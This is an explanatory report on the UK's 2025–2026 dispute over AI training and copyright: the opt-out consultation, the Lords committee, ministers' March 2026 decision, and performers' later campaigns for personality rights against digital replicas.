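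The form asked which option people preferred, and about 300 respondents, or 3 per cent, chose Option 3, the opt-out. The other 97 per cent cannot all be counted as rejecting it, because they include about 150 people who expressed no preference and about 50 who wanted Option 2, which would have given developers more freedom than the opt-out. Some of those who chose Option 1 or Option 0 might also have accepted an opt-out as a second choice, although the written answers suggest that most creators would not.

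The percentages do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part, many at the campaigners' urging. But the response showed that thousands of people cared enough to answer a long technical consultation, and that the creative sector was almost united against the plan. Ministers could expect the same people to fight any bill.

The government also reported that most respondents from the creative industries wanted licences in all cases, while most from the technology sector favoured Option 2 or Option 3. The overall count therefore depended on how many people replied from each sector. It could not settle what the law should be, but it did show that the compromise had few supporters.

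### Why was there no workable opt-out?

Kendall and Nandy explained their thinking to the Lords committee on 13 January 2026. Kendall called it "a genuine reset moment", and news coverage led with the phrase, including Reuters' *Britain seeks 'reset' in copyright battle between AI and creators* (2026). Nandy said that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model". When asked, neither minister would commit to following Australia in ruling out a broad new exception.

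Oliver Ilott, the official in charge of AI at the technology department, gave the most useful explanation. According to the transcript published by the Communications and Digital Committee, he said that a difficult opt-out burdens creators, especially those who work alone. If opting out is very easy, "everyone just withdraws their material from the market", and the exception no longer gives developers the access it was meant to provide. Creators had made the first objection and AI companies the second. Better technology could make opting out easier for creators, but developers would then have less material to use.

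Ilott also gave an example of how hard it would be to apply an opt-out online. Suppose a novelist has opted out of AI training, and a blogger who hasn't opted out quotes a paragraph of the novel in a review. The web page contains nothing a crawler can use to identify that paragraph as the novelist's, so a developer can't easily tell which text it may use.

Nandy told peers that the opt-out had problems that ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" before the consultation. This was only partly convincing, because the government had admitted in the consultation paper that the existing tools fell short, and Ed Newton-Rex had published his objections a month before the paper appeared. The new discovery was probably that the working groups couldn't solve these problems. Nandy said the difficulties might not be insurmountable, but the government did not yet have "a workable opt-out proposal".

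In 2024, ministers had promised not to introduce the exception until a workable system existed. None existed yet, so they could not go ahead with Option 3 without breaking that promise, whatever the campaigners thought of it.

Nandy also made a promise at the hearing that the government soon weakened. Lord Knight asked whether transparency rules would be mandatory once a workable solution existed. Nandy replied, "We have previously given a commitment that we will legislate for that", and added that she had not yet heard a reason to change course. Two months later the government proposed to develop best practice, which would "inform any future potential legislation". Kendall had hinted at a reason during the hearing when she said that many AI companies, especially the larger ones, thought detailed disclosure too onerous and would "just carry on" in the United States, where Britain has no control.

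### What did the Lords committee recommend?

The committee published its report on 6 March 2026, after hearing 21 witnesses and receiving 29 written submissions. It urged ministers to rule out an exception with an opt-out and to publish a final decision on AI and copyright within 12 months. In the meantime, it wanted them to state publicly that commercial developers operating in the UK should obtain licences for training. It also called for a legal duty of transparency and for protection against digital replicas, AI-made imitations of a real person's face, voice or performance. One of the committee's members, Lionel Tarassenko, had signed the AI founders' letter against Beeban Kidron's disclosure amendments.

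The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee found little evidence that a weaker copyright law would greatly expand British AI. Antony Walker of techUK had told it that copyright was about as important as energy prices and access to capital. But the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, a research body, saw "little evidence that copyright is the main reason" why AI firms put important operations elsewhere. The committee also pointed to the government's plan for the AI industry, which contained little about copyright. Ministers reported that they had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments within a year. They had done so without changing copyright law, though a new exception might still have helped.

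Developers had complained that the law was uncertain. The committee replied that developers would not need a new exception if they were confident that existing ones covered commercial training. It thought they doubted that their own practices would survive a court case, and that a new exception would reduce that risk by weakening copyright. A company might still want a clear statute to avoid the expense of a case it expected to win. But the committee was right that the change would do more than clarify the law, because copyright owners would lose a right they believed they already had to refuse or charge for the use of their work.

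Peers also heard that the delay was costing creators money. Reema Selhi of DACS, the artists' collecting society, said that when it approached image-generating companies about licences, many told it they would "wait and see" what came of the consultation. A developer has little reason to pay for something that Parliament may soon make free, so on this account, merely considering an exception could hurt the licensing market. But Alina Trapova, a copyright lecturer at University College London, urged policymakers to "slow down" and rely on evidence.

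The committee's economic comparison was weaker. It set the AI sector's contribution of about £12 billion a year against £124 billion from the creative industries, but these figures don't measure how much either sector stood to gain or lose from a change in the law.

The report came out only 12 days before the government's own, too late to influence it much. The January hearing probably had more effect, since it made both ministers say in public that the opt-out didn't work.

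### What exactly did ministers decide on 18 March?

Kendall's written statement, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), said that the creative industries had "overwhelmingly rejected" the opt-out and that the government had listened. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* pointed out that sources close to Kyle had said much the same ten months earlier. But a formal statement to Parliament would make it harder for a later minister to revive the preference quietly.

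The decision was narrower than some headlines suggested. In its accompanying report, the UK government dealt with each option separately:

- Option 0, the existing law, stays in force unless Parliament changes it. Ministers did not choose it as a permanent policy.
- Under Option 1, they considered making foreign-trained models comply with UK copyright law, but proposed no such change "at this time". They feared that developers might delay their models in Britain or withdraw them.
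- They proposed not to take forward Option 2, the broad exception, again "at this time".
- Option 3, the opt-out, was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", which is weaker than a promise never to introduce it.

The law firm Osborne Clarke told its clients that "all options remain on the table". A songwriter's legal position on 19 March was therefore the same as before the consultation. The government's only firm proposal to change copyright law was a separate one, to end the UK's special protection for works that a computer generates without a human author.

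Ministers also kept open the possibility of a narrower exception. The most popular alternative that respondents suggested was an exception for particular uses, such as scientific research or finding harmful material online. A company might then copy journal articles it had lawful access to when looking for new medicines, but it could not copy songs to train a music generator that competed with songwriters. This would answer some of the researchers' complaints, but it would not give chatbot developers what they wanted, and general-purpose models would probably still be trained in America. The government had yet to work out the exception's limits or effects.

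Another alternative was a broad exception with compulsory payment, which India was considering. Developers could use any lawfully accessible work but would have to pay a fee, which collecting societies would share out. The government expected that setting a fee everyone considered fair would be hard. Creators would also lose the right to refuse, and Ilott told peers that letting them opt out would bring back the individual negotiations that a compulsory fee replaces.

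In place of a decision on the exception, Kendall announced four strands of work:

- **Digital replicas:** a consultation in the summer on how to prevent harm from unauthorised imitations while allowing legitimate uses.
- **Labelling:** a taskforce on how to label AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn.
- **Creator control and transparency:** a review of the tools that creators can use to control their work online, and of best practice in disclosing training material.
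- **Independent creatives:** a working group on whether government should help individuals and small organisations to license their work.

Digital replicas and labelling concern what AI systems produce, not what developers copy to train them. The other two strands are closer to the original dispute, but neither would settle whether a company needs permission to train on a novel. Kendall gave dates for some of this work but not for a decision on copyright.

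The government also confirmed its plan for a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. The pilot involved public institutions, and officials had told peers it would last 12 months, with a review halfway through. They wanted to test whether developers would pay for collections that nobody had yet sold or even digitised. Nandy thought bodies such as the British Library and the National Archives were "sitting on a goldmine". Individual creators, such as freelance illustrators, might later sell through the exchange if the pilot works, but it had little to offer them at first.

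Kendall cited the Lords committee in support of taking more time. The committee had agreed that ministers should gather evidence before deciding, but it had also warned that no solution would satisfy everyone and that waiting for one that did could make matters worse. In their formal reply, which the committee published in May 2026, ministers confirmed that current law already required licences. They still had no preferred option and had not agreed to rule out an exception, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

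### Which explanation fits best?

In March 2026 the government gave three reasons for dropping its preference: the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries. Political pressure best explains the first step, because ministers began to back away in early May 2025, before officials had finished reading the responses and long before the working groups met. By then ministers knew that the creative sector was almost united, that peers had defeated them in January and that Labour MPs were uneasy. Kyle said he had changed course "because I am listening to what people want".

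It's impossible to say which part of the campaign mattered most, because the newspaper wraps, the musicians' letters, the lobbying of MPs and the consultation responses all opposed the opt-out within a few months. Kidron's amendments to the Data Bill may have been decisive, because they gave opponents something to vote on. Without the bill, ministers could have ignored the protests for longer.

Kyle had already backed away from the opt-out when the bill became law in June 2025, so Parliament's deadline can't have caused the original change of mind. The deadline did force the government to publish a position on 18 March 2026, whether or not it was ready. The Act also required ministers to assess all four options, which made it harder for them to rely on the brief 2024 assessment that had favoured the opt-out.

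Weak evidence is a better explanation for the second step, the failure to choose a replacement. The government admitted that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affected AI in the UK, and its impact assessment gave no monetary estimates for any option. But the evidence had been no better in December 2024, when ministers named a preferred option. Ministers treated this weakness as a reason for caution only after a mistake had become politically riskier. They could also support AI companies without a dispute with musicians, through measures including £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit and £1 billion for public supercomputers.

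The AI industry's doubts made it easier for ministers to drop Option 3. They had presented it as a compromise and might have defended it against creators if developers had wanted it badly, but many developers wanted the broad exception instead. Kendall told peers that many AI companies, large and small, "did not support it either for different reasons". The industry wasn't united against the opt-out, but its lukewarm support did little to offset creators' fierce opposition.

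Events abroad also fit the second step better than the first. Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025 and India published its payment plan that December, both after Kyle had backed away. American courts were dealing with more than 70 AI copyright cases, and the EU's highest court had been asked to interpret the European exception. The effect of a British exception would depend heavily on the American cases. If developers win them, they can keep training in the United States and would have little need for a British exception. If they lose, an exception could make Britain one of the few places where they can train without paying, and creators, including those in other countries, would lose much more from it. The government expected the law in America and the EU to become clearer within a year, which gave it a reason to wait.

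## How did creative bodies receive the decision, and what have they sought since?

Creative bodies were relieved by the announcement of 18 March 2026, but several warned that the dispute wasn't over, because ministers no longer preferred the opt-out but hadn't ruled it out. Over the next nine months campaigners kept asking for a law on disclosure, and performers pressed harder for a legal right over their faces and voices. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and rearranged the departments responsible. At the end of November the government still hadn't opened the consultation on digital replicas promised for the summer.

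### Relief and suspicion

Equity, the actors' union, welcomed a "marked change of approach". Its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, said in a statement carried by Screen Daily that "selling out the UK's creative industries to benefit US tech companies" would have been "national self-sabotage". But he called the decision a "pause", a more accurate description than some news coverage gave. UK Music, an umbrella body that had campaigned mainly for transparency, also welcomed the decision.

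The Publishers Association welcomed the decision, but its chief executive, Dan Conway, told Publishers Weekly that "not all potentially damaging avenues have been closed down". He wanted ministers to also rule out exceptions for science and research, which he said could be "even more damaging" than the original plan.

Conway's warning is plausible for academic publishers, who are an important part of his membership, but much less so for the rest. A research exception would cover far fewer uses than Option 3, the exception with an opt-out, and would probably do less harm to a publisher of novels. But a company that publishes medical journals sells mainly to universities, hospitals and drug firms, the customers a research exception would help. Under Option 3, the company could at least have reserved its rights. The existing exception for non-commercial research does not allow that, and a wider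 one might not either.

The Society of Authors was more worried about delay. Its chief executive, Anna Ganley, called the decision "a hard-won moment for authors and creators", but warned that further inaction would have a "catastrophic and irreversible impact" on all British authors. Her claim about all authors is hard to defend, because AI affects poets and advertising copywriters so differently. Her complaint about uncertainty has better support. The artists' collecting society DACS had told peers that some AI companies were putting off licences until they knew what the government would do, and the decision on 18 March gave those companies no reason to stop waiting.

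A week before the announcement, Ganley's union launched a British version of "Human Authored", an American scheme that certifies that a person wrote a book. The label doesn't depend on ministers and may help authors compete with machine-written books, but it doesn't help them against companies that have copied their work.

Two of the campaign's leading figures were dissatisfied. Ed Newton-Rex, who had organised the silent album and the empty book, pointed out that the opt-out remained an option, since ministers had declined to rule out any of the four under consideration. Beeban Kidron, whose amendments had delayed the Data Bill, blamed a lack of political will, as she had during the votes of 2025. She had spent half a year trying to secure a disclosure duty, but the government now proposed to work on best practice instead, at least for the time being.

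Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, thought ministers were right to halt the reforms. But she said it felt like "going back to square one", and that "we are no further forward than we were two years ago". This was a fair description of the law. In March 2024, talks on a voluntary code of practice had just collapsed, and Parliament had put no duty on AI developers since. She found the early licensing deals encouraging but also took them as a sign that the government had left industry to sort the matter out alone.

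The decision was not a victory for the technology industry either. Its trade body, techUK, was still asking for clearer rules in 2026, and developers that wanted to train AI models in Britain faced the same legal risk as before.

Representatives of the creative industries called an emergency summit for 30 March to discuss the announcement and what to do next, which suggests they did not see the decision as a win.

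### A new prime minister

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026. The next day World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported that he had appointed Kanishka Narayan to the new Cabinet role, and that the omission of intellectual property from the job had prompted fresh calls for stronger representation. Narayan knew the subject, and in May had told an industry audience that the government saw intellectual property as a strategic economic tool. A job title is weak evidence of a policy, but copyright owners had some reason to notice the omission.

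In March, the technology and culture departments published the copyright report with the Intellectual Property Office. By late August, a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was answering questions about AI and copyright. Lisa Nandy remained culture secretary, and her department now had "Digital" in its name.

Baroness Keeley chairs the Lords committee that had urged ministers to rule out the opt-out. In *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, an article for Rolling Stone UK, Keeley (2026) appealed to the new prime minister's taste in music, asking him to read her committee's conclusions if he wanted another generation of bands like Oasis and The Smiths. She praised him for moving within days to cut business rates for music venues. That request was much easier to grant than protections against AI, since no other industry objects when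 concert halls pay less tax.

Keeley wrote that creators were losing control of their "works and identities". Most of the campaign in 2025 was about works, meaning songs, books and pictures that somebody owned and a developer had copied. By the summer of 2026, politicians and unions were also talking about creators' identities, a fairly new concern.

On 13 October, three months after the change of government, Dinenage sent six questions to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, and asked for answers by 30 October. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), first asks which minister and which department are now responsible for AI and copyright. The culture department had said only that it would work with others.

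Which department leads matters outside government because that department will probably write the first draft of any new law. A department responsible for business and science will hear constantly from companies that want access to data, while a culture department will hear from people who want to charge for it. Dinenage also asked what ministers were doing to ensure that the government's AI strategy took account of copyright and creators' interests.

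### The demand for disclosure

Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, repeated creators' oldest practical demand to the government, that developers disclose what they train on. It asked for a statutory duty to disclose copyright works in enough detail for creators to recognise their own, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. The petition opened on 29 April and had passed 10,000 signatures by 12 August, which obliged the government to reply. It would have needed 100,000 for MPs to consider a debate.

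Officials replied on 27 August that greater transparency "can help right holders assert their rights". They said they were working out what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. They would then decide "whether there is an appropriate role for government", and would consider a statutory duty among other proposals.

The government had been retreating from this commitment all year. In January Nandy spoke of legislating, in March the government proposed work on best practice instead, and by August it was no longer sure that it had a role. None of these statements was a refusal. Officials had real questions to settle about how much detail a developer can supply, though they had been asking them since December 2024.

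Even some of the campaign's allies had become less specific. Dinenage told ALCS, the authors' collecting society, in September that trust between creators and AI companies required the companies to be open about what they were using and how. Asked how this might work in practice, she said the government should bring the two sides together to discuss it. Ministers had already done so in late 2025, through working groups on transparency and the other disputed subjects. Kidron had always objected that developers could attend such talks indefinitely without disclosing anything.

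Dinenage was more definite about licensing. She thought collective licences, which cover many owners' works at once, would be the best way to stop small rights holders and independent creators from being "swallowed up". She also welcomed the government's appointment of its first Freelance Champions, who will speak for freelancers across the creative industries. The Champions have no particular power over AI companies, but they will support the industry's response to an official review of working conditions and sit on a joint forum of industry and government.

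She had also supported another source of income for creators and performers, a small charge on sales of devices that store and play creative work. More than 50 countries have such schemes, and her committee recommended one for Britain in 2024. The government replied that people may copy less now that they stream so much, and that it needed more research. The charge would pay for private copying by the public, not for AI training, but the government has given a similar answer in the AI dispute.

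In November UK Music returned to the government with a list of concerns. *UK Music Urges Government Action on AI, Brexit and Funding* (Auburn, 2026) reported that the music industry had contributed a record £8.4 billion to the economy in 2025. Lobbyists use such figures to show ministers what there is to protect. A sceptic could reply that the industry had just had its best year while AI companies were training on its songs. We can't infer much about songwriters from the total, because it covers the whole industry, which can have a good year even when someone who writes music for advertisements has a bad one.

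### Four promises, nine months later

In March, Liz Kendall announced four strands of work instead of making a decision. Only two had dates, and the government visibly missed one.

| Strand | Promise in March 2026 | Latest public position |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas | Consultation in the summer | Not open on 30 November; due to start before the end of the year |
| Labelling AI content | Taskforce, with an interim report in the autumn | In October, Dinenage asked about progress in setting up the taskforce and whether the report was still due in the autumn |
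| Creator control and transparency | Review of tools and best practice | Officials were gathering views in August; Dinenage asked in October when they would publish |
| Independent creatives | Working group | Ministers were "establishing" the group in August |

The change of prime minister explains only some of the delay. New ministers need time to read their papers, and some of the officials had new departments, but the government had four months between Kendall's statement and Burnham's arrival. Five months after the statement, it still said it was setting up the working group.

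For a freelance illustrator, the delay to the last two strands probably matters most. The review was supposed to examine tools that might help her keep her pictures out of AI training, and the group was supposed to consider whether the government should help her sell them. With labelling, her customers would at least know which pictures were made by AI.

### Australia looks at Britain

In October 2025 Australian ministers ruled out an exception for text and data mining, but in March 2026 Kendall still named Australia among the countries "trying to find a way through".

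By October 2026 the Australian government was considering an opt-out after all. IBTimes UK presented it as the exemption Britain had "scrapped". In November, Elton John sent a recorded appeal to the Aria music awards.

The technical findings from the British case largely apply in Australia too. An Australian songwriter has the same tools as a British one, and the same trouble reserving her rights over a copy of her song that a stranger has uploaded. The official Oliver Ilott had described to peers a dilemma in which an opt-out is either too hard for creators or too easy to be useful to developers. That dilemma doesn't depend on British law.

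The political lesson is less certain, because British ministers put the opt-out plan aside without ruling it out. "Scrapped" is therefore too strong, and an Australian minister who favoured an opt-out could fairly answer that the British government was still undecided. Australia's experience is also a warning to British campaigners. Its ministers had gone further than Britain's by publicly rejecting an exception, but within a year officials were looking at one again. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition had asked British ministers for the same kind of statement, which would have been worth having but wouldn't have bound the next minister.

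### Why performers want something else

Even a complete victory on copyright would not have stopped people from using AI to imitate actors. Suppose a studio licenses ten of its films, all featuring the same actor, to a company that trains a video generator. The company has sought permission and paid, as the campaigners asked. The actor gets whatever share her contracts give her, which may be nothing. A customer could then use the generator to make a diet pill advertisement with her face and voice.

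She may have no copyright claim. The films belong to the studio, and the new scene might not reproduce any part of them. British law protects recordings of her performance but gives her no general right to her face or voice. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, said that performers in the UK have "no direct protections" against digital replicas. He also thought that anyone who used an actor's voice to make a deepfake had "probably infringed someone's IP rights". That rights holder might be a film studio, which could decide not to sue.

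Enser's comments appear in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of reports from the Guardian, Deadline and Variety. His point, which also recurred in the arguments about licensing, is that copyright protects whoever owns it, and for performers that is often the company that hired them.

The usual remedy is a personality right, which would give people legal control over the use of their likeness and voice. Equity's annual conference passed a motion on it in 2025, before the government retreated from the opt-out, according to Morning Star's *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI*. The union wanted its members to be able to license their likenesses as well as protect them. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers later asked for a similar right that would cover a photographer's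 style, which is much harder to define than a face.

### Refusing the scanner

Equity acted without waiting for Parliament. Film and television producers often scan actors on set, using cameras to build a digital model of the body and face that effects artists can animate. The scan is useful for a dangerous stunt or a crowd scene, but the file still exists after the job ends, and an actor who agreed to one shot may not know where it goes next.

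In June 2025 the union was negotiating a new agreement with Pact, the producers' trade body. The agreement sets minimum pay and conditions for film and television work, including contracts with streaming companies such as Netflix and Disney Plus. Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections* reported that 1,472 people had signed an open letter refusing any deal without "key protections" on AI. The signatories included Tamsin Greig, Emma D'Arcy and Alan Davies.

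The signatories also complained of being scanned without "informed consent" and of not knowing how producers stored their data. Far Out's *1,500 actors claim they have been digitally scanned for AI without consent* applied the scanning complaint to every signatory. The number is better evidence of how many people supported the union's position in the talks than of how many had been scanned. Fleming said members were "industrial action ready" and threatened to take Pact, the BBC, ITV and Disney to court.

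Later that year British actors voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scans on set, in a campaign backed by Harriet Walter and Hugh Bonneville. The vote gave their union leverage that novelists and photographers had never had, because a producer needs an actor's cooperation to make a scan, while a developer can copy a book without the author's help.

By the end of November 2026, Equity's members were voting on a deal with Pact that had four parts on AI, including one on digital replicas. The union had failed to get contractual safeguards on "digital replica deletion", so what happens to a replica file after filming was still partly unsettled.

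A union agreement can't fully protect performers, because it covers only the producers who sign it. Someone with a video generator doesn't need a scan of an actor, since her published films and interviews may be enough to imitate her. Performers also need a law that covers people who wouldn't negotiate with Equity, such as the anonymous maker of the diet-pill advertisement.

### Who should own a voice?

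The first big appeal to Burnham came in late August, when more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan, Matt Lucas and Bonneville, wrote to him in support of Save Our Voices, a campaign against AI voice cloning. Its organisers said software could now clone a voice convincingly in about three seconds, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026).

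Save Our Voices Now (2026) demanded that every person own their voice as intellectual property. If a voice appeared on a platform, the AI developer would have to prove that the speaker had consented. People would be able to enforce the right in British courts against any platform with British users, wherever the company was based.

The second and third demands address two problems that had made copyright hard to use against AI companies. Owners couldn't find out what developers had copied, and much of the copying happened abroad. Both problems are smaller with replicas. An actor can recognise her own voice, and if people in Britain hear the replica, at least part of the harm happens there. A British court might still struggle to collect damages from a company with no money in the country.

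Putting the burden of proof on developers would also have a drawback. When a customer uploads a recording and says it's his own voice, the cloning service can't tell whether he is lying unless it checks. Requiring the service to have him read out a new sentence seems reasonable. The rule would be much harder to apply to a general model that was trained on thousands of speakers and happens to produce a voice like one of them.

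Ownership is the most awkward part, because owners can sell what they own. If the law made a voice ordinary property, a studio could ask for it along with the film rights. Young actors sign the contracts they are offered, so they might lose control of their voices for good, as musicians have lost control of their work by selling the copyrights.

The campaign attracted famous supporters more easily than signatures. In the parliamentary petition *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, which the organisers promoted, Caulfield had asked since 6 July for clearer "copyright ownership" of people's voices. In late August, the petition had 583 of the 10,000 signatures it needed for a reply. "Copyright" was probably the wrong word, since copyright protects works such as songs and recordings, not voices themselves.

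In September, a few days after the performers' letter, the government said it would consult on digital replicas. *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) says the announcement followed "sustained pressure from the entertainment industry". Pressure may explain the timing, but Kendall had already announced the same consultation in March, and it had been promised for the summer.

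Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, proposed tackling the problem through data protection. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she set out a bill, planned for 9 September, to ban "digital twins" of people who had not given explicit permission.

Her definition covers deepfakes and the profiles that platforms build from people's purchases and viewing habits to predict their behaviour. Consent would have to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", a stricter requirement than agreeing to a line in a standard contract, and children under 13 couldn't give it.

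Treating a likeness as personal data avoids the danger of people selling it outright. But the bill would cover much of online advertising as well as fake actors, which would give it many more opponents. Onwurah also allowed for exemptions covering people who have died, so the bill might not have stopped a studio from using a dead actor's likeness in another film. She proposed it under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to propose a bill, and bills introduced this way seldom become law.

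### Equity's letter

On 30 September, Nandy promised the Labour conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images". Responding for Equity the same day, Fleming welcomed the pledge and asked her to introduce personality rights. He argued that performers were at high risk because recordings of their work were so widely available, but that "these risks are there for anyone" (Equity, 2026).

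Two months later Equity published an open letter to Nandy. Kate Winslet, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Olivia Colman and Brian Cox signed it, as did Ian McKellen, who had also signed the musicians' and writers' letter to Keir Starmer in 2025. The signing page, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, recorded 5,000 signatures by 25 November. Jacob Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, put the total above 6,000 on 30 November, the day newspapers covered the letter. Equity said more than 5,000 of the signatories were members, though supporters could also sign.

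Under the union's plan, professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Everyone could object to an unauthorised replica or to a false claim that they had said or done something. The rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Limiting licences by use and period would partly address the worry about young actors signing away their rights permanently, provided that the law also stopped studios from demanding unlimited licences.

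The word "mannerisms" will cause trouble, because impressionists make their living from other people's mannerisms and actors borrow them constantly. The letter is about AI-generated replicas, so a comedian on a stage should be safe, but a satirist who uses AI to put a minister's face in a sketch might not be. Lord Knight raised the same difficulty when Doran asked for her right in 2025.

The signatories were not quite consistent about which replicas they wanted to stop. They first referred to "unauthorised and malicious" replicas, but later asked for rights to prevent "malicious" ones. A producer who reuses an extra's scan to fill a stadium scene does so to save a day's wages, not out of malice. A law that covered only malicious replicas would miss this case, which Equity had spent more than a year arguing about with Pact.

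They also overstated the gap in the law by writing that there were "no protections in place". One of their three examples was sexual deepfakes, and it is already a crime in the UK to create or share fake intimate images of someone without permission. The law covers the other two, lost work for performers and fake videos of politicians, less well. Combining all three broadened the union's cause far beyond actors, but it also let ministers act on abuse, the subject of Nandy's conference pledge, and leave pay for later.

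In the second paragraph, the signatories returned to the old dispute, accusing AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works". A personality right wouldn't settle that complaint, because it could stop a company from selling an imitation of Winslet but not from training on her films. It also wouldn't help an actor who loses a job to an invented face that resembles nobody.

The culture department answered one of Dinenage's six questions, a month after her deadline. It said it would look at ways to protect image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", and that the consultation would begin before the end of the year.

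In the first week of December, Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property expert, started another petition, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). She had already made the case to musicians in *Beyond Copyright*, an article for the Musicians' Union about why copyright might not protect their voices and images. Her petition asks for a "publicity right", the American term for control over the commercial use of a person's identity. A right limited to commercial use would help the actor in the diet-pill advertisement and leave more room for satire, but it might not help a politician whose speech was faked for non-commercial reasons.
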